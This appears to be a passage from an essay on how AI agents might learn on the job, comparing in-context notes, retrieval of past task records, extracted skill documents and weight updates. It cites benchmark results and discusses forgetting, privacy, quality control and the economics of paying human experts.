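Even a perfect pipeline can prepare a model only for work that a person or a model thought of in advance. The biologist who looks for macrophages also needs a model that she can correct on Monday and that will be right on Tuesday. The correction could be stored in several places.

A model can keep notes in its context, writing down what went wrong and reading the note before its next attempt. Reflexion is a well-known method of this kind. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for a 7B Alibaba model in AlfWorld, the simulated house. The model completed 42.7% of its chores with Reflexion and 29.9% with a plain prompt. These figures come from different papers, so some of the difference may be due to how each team ran the test.

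**Retrieval of past experience.** The system stores complete records of earlier tasks, finds those most similar to the new task and puts them in the prompt. Ferraz and colleagues tried this with Ministral 3-8B, a small model, without changing its weights. With four records in the prompt, the model's success rate in AlfWorld rose from 4.5% to 64.2%. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks, retrieval raised it from 10.4% to at most 35.2%.

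These gains are large, but the records came from a scripted expert, a program that could already do most of the chores, rather than from the model's own experience. The model also needed records of similar chores. On the harder types, it succeeded 65% of the time when the store included records of those types and 7% when it contained only easier ones. A laboratory with no record of a similar slide would get little help from this method.

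**Skills extracted from records.** A model can condense records into a "skill", a short document of instructions that an agent opens when needed. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write skills from records of its earlier runs, then tested them on other tasks. On 514 tasks in customer and staff support, the best of six kinds of skill raised the success rate by 3.8 percentage points, from 48.9%. On APEX-Agents, the best gain was 1.6 percentage points, from 26.6%. A firm should expect smaller gains, because both figures are for the best of the six kinds.

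Some skills did harm. One kind lowered success on hotel bookings by 4.4 points. A car insurance skill turned one American state's requirement into a general rule, an easy mistake to make after seeing only a few cases.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) updated models' weights by training them on the results of their own trial actions. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the model tried a different action and observed the result. For example, if it entered an invalid date while booking a flight, it got an error message. In one version, the model learned to predict such results. In the other, it wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better and was trained on that explanation.

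On WebShop, the online shop, Llama-3.1-8B reached 47.3% by imitating demonstrations, 58.6% with the first version and 58.2% with the second. Both versions beat imitation of the full set of demonstrations even when they used only an eighth of it. More demonstrations still improved the results, so the trial actions reduced the need for expert examples but did not remove it.

Zhang and colleagues did all of this during training, in environments where a wrong click did no damage. An agent at a bank can't press every button in the payment system to find out what it does. Of the four approaches, only this one changes the model itself, and it is also the furthest from learning while in real use.

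### Preparation that makes later learning easier

Patel's dilemma was that if models will soon learn on the job, preparing them in advance is pointless, and if they won't, preparing them is a sign that AGI isn't near. Ferraz and colleagues found a result between these two cases. They fine-tuned Ministral on the easier types of chore, once in the ordinary way and once with retrieved records in the prompt during training, then tested both versions on the harder types, which neither had been fine-tuned on.

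| Version | Easier chores | Harder chores |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, with records | 54.8% | 47.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no records | 98.6% | 34.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with records | 97.3% | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuned to use records, with records | 97.3% | 88.5% |

The last version had learned during preparation how to learn from a record, which helped it with types of chore outside its training. The records still had to be supplied, and here they showed harder chores.

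The same version could also learn from failure. When Ferraz and colleagues had it attempt 61 of the harder AlfWorld chores without any records, it failed all of them. It did substantially better the second time, with only its own failed attempts as records. In ScienceWorld, the same procedure made it worse. The researchers suspect the ScienceWorld training had too little variety to teach the model to use its mistakes.

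### Forgetting, privacy and quality control

A model that changed its weights every night would repeatedly run into the forgetting that affects specialist models. ParetoRSI-Gym gives some idea of what could happen, since the score fell after the round with the best practice results in 24 of 45 combinations of agent, model and subject. A firm whose model improved at invoices on Tuesday might find on Wednesday that it had become worse at contracts.

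Notes, records and skills avoid this because they don't change the weights. They are limited by how well the model can use a long prompt. In ScienceWorld, retrieving four records was hardly better than retrieving two, and badly matched records sometimes lowered the score. The cost of running the model also rises roughly in proportion to the number of records.

Privacy is a problem for every method that uses records of real work. A support conversation contains a customer's name and complaint, and a consultant's files contain her client's accounts. Kang and colleagues note that, for this reason, firms can't always inspect or grade such records on a large scale. They tested withholding information about which runs succeeded from the miner, the model that writes the skills. On the support tasks, the resulting skills did 3.1 points worse on average than skills written from the same runs with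 the outcomes shown, and there was no clear overall gain over having no skill.

Firms could also record employees at work and train models on the recordings. This would supply what Reed says is missing from the web, the record of somebody doing a job, and would take almost no extra hours. Models would still learn from people, but nobody would be employed to teach them. A recording would show that a consultant deleted a chart but not why, and it might not show whether the client liked the result. Employees might also object to training a system that could replace them.

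If a developer trained one shared model on recordings from many firms, the model might reveal one firm's secrets to another. A separate LoRA correction for each firm would reduce that risk, but every firm would need a new one whenever the base model changed.

Quality control is easier with text than with changes to a model's weights. A manager can read a skill document, correct its rule about car insurance and delete the document if it does harm, but nobody can read a weight change this way. The bank that needed 3,000 successful payments before it trusted an agent would have to start counting again after every weight update.

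This may be why text is the form that has reached everyday products. Kang and colleagues used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that shows the model a list of installed skills and lets it choose which to open. OpenAI's products summarise old material so that an agent can continue a long task. Patel predicted that developers would release a first version of continual learning in 2026. Whether they have depends on whether a growing library of skills counts. Such a library probably wouldn't satisfy Patel, who wants a model he can coach for months, as he does his editors.

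### Why rising payments to experts don't settle it

Developers are paying people more than ever to teach models. Mercor took in more money in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. If models were already good substitutes for experts, we might expect these payments to fall.

Spending on human experts can rise while their share of the teaching shrinks. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 hours of expert work and a million practice tasks this year, then 200,000 hours and 20 million tasks next year. Its expert hours double, but the expert time per task falls to a tenth. Mercor's revenue would look healthy in both years. Synthetic tasks could also increase demand for experts, because a good rubric becomes more valuable when a pipeline can apply it to thousands of new cases.

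A developer can generate 20,000 programming problems for little more than the cost of computing, so it has no obvious reason to pay a lawyer $400 an hour unless she provides something its models can't yet produce as well. We can't tell from these payments whether law and programming differ in some lasting way or whether nobody has yet built a good enough grader for legal work.
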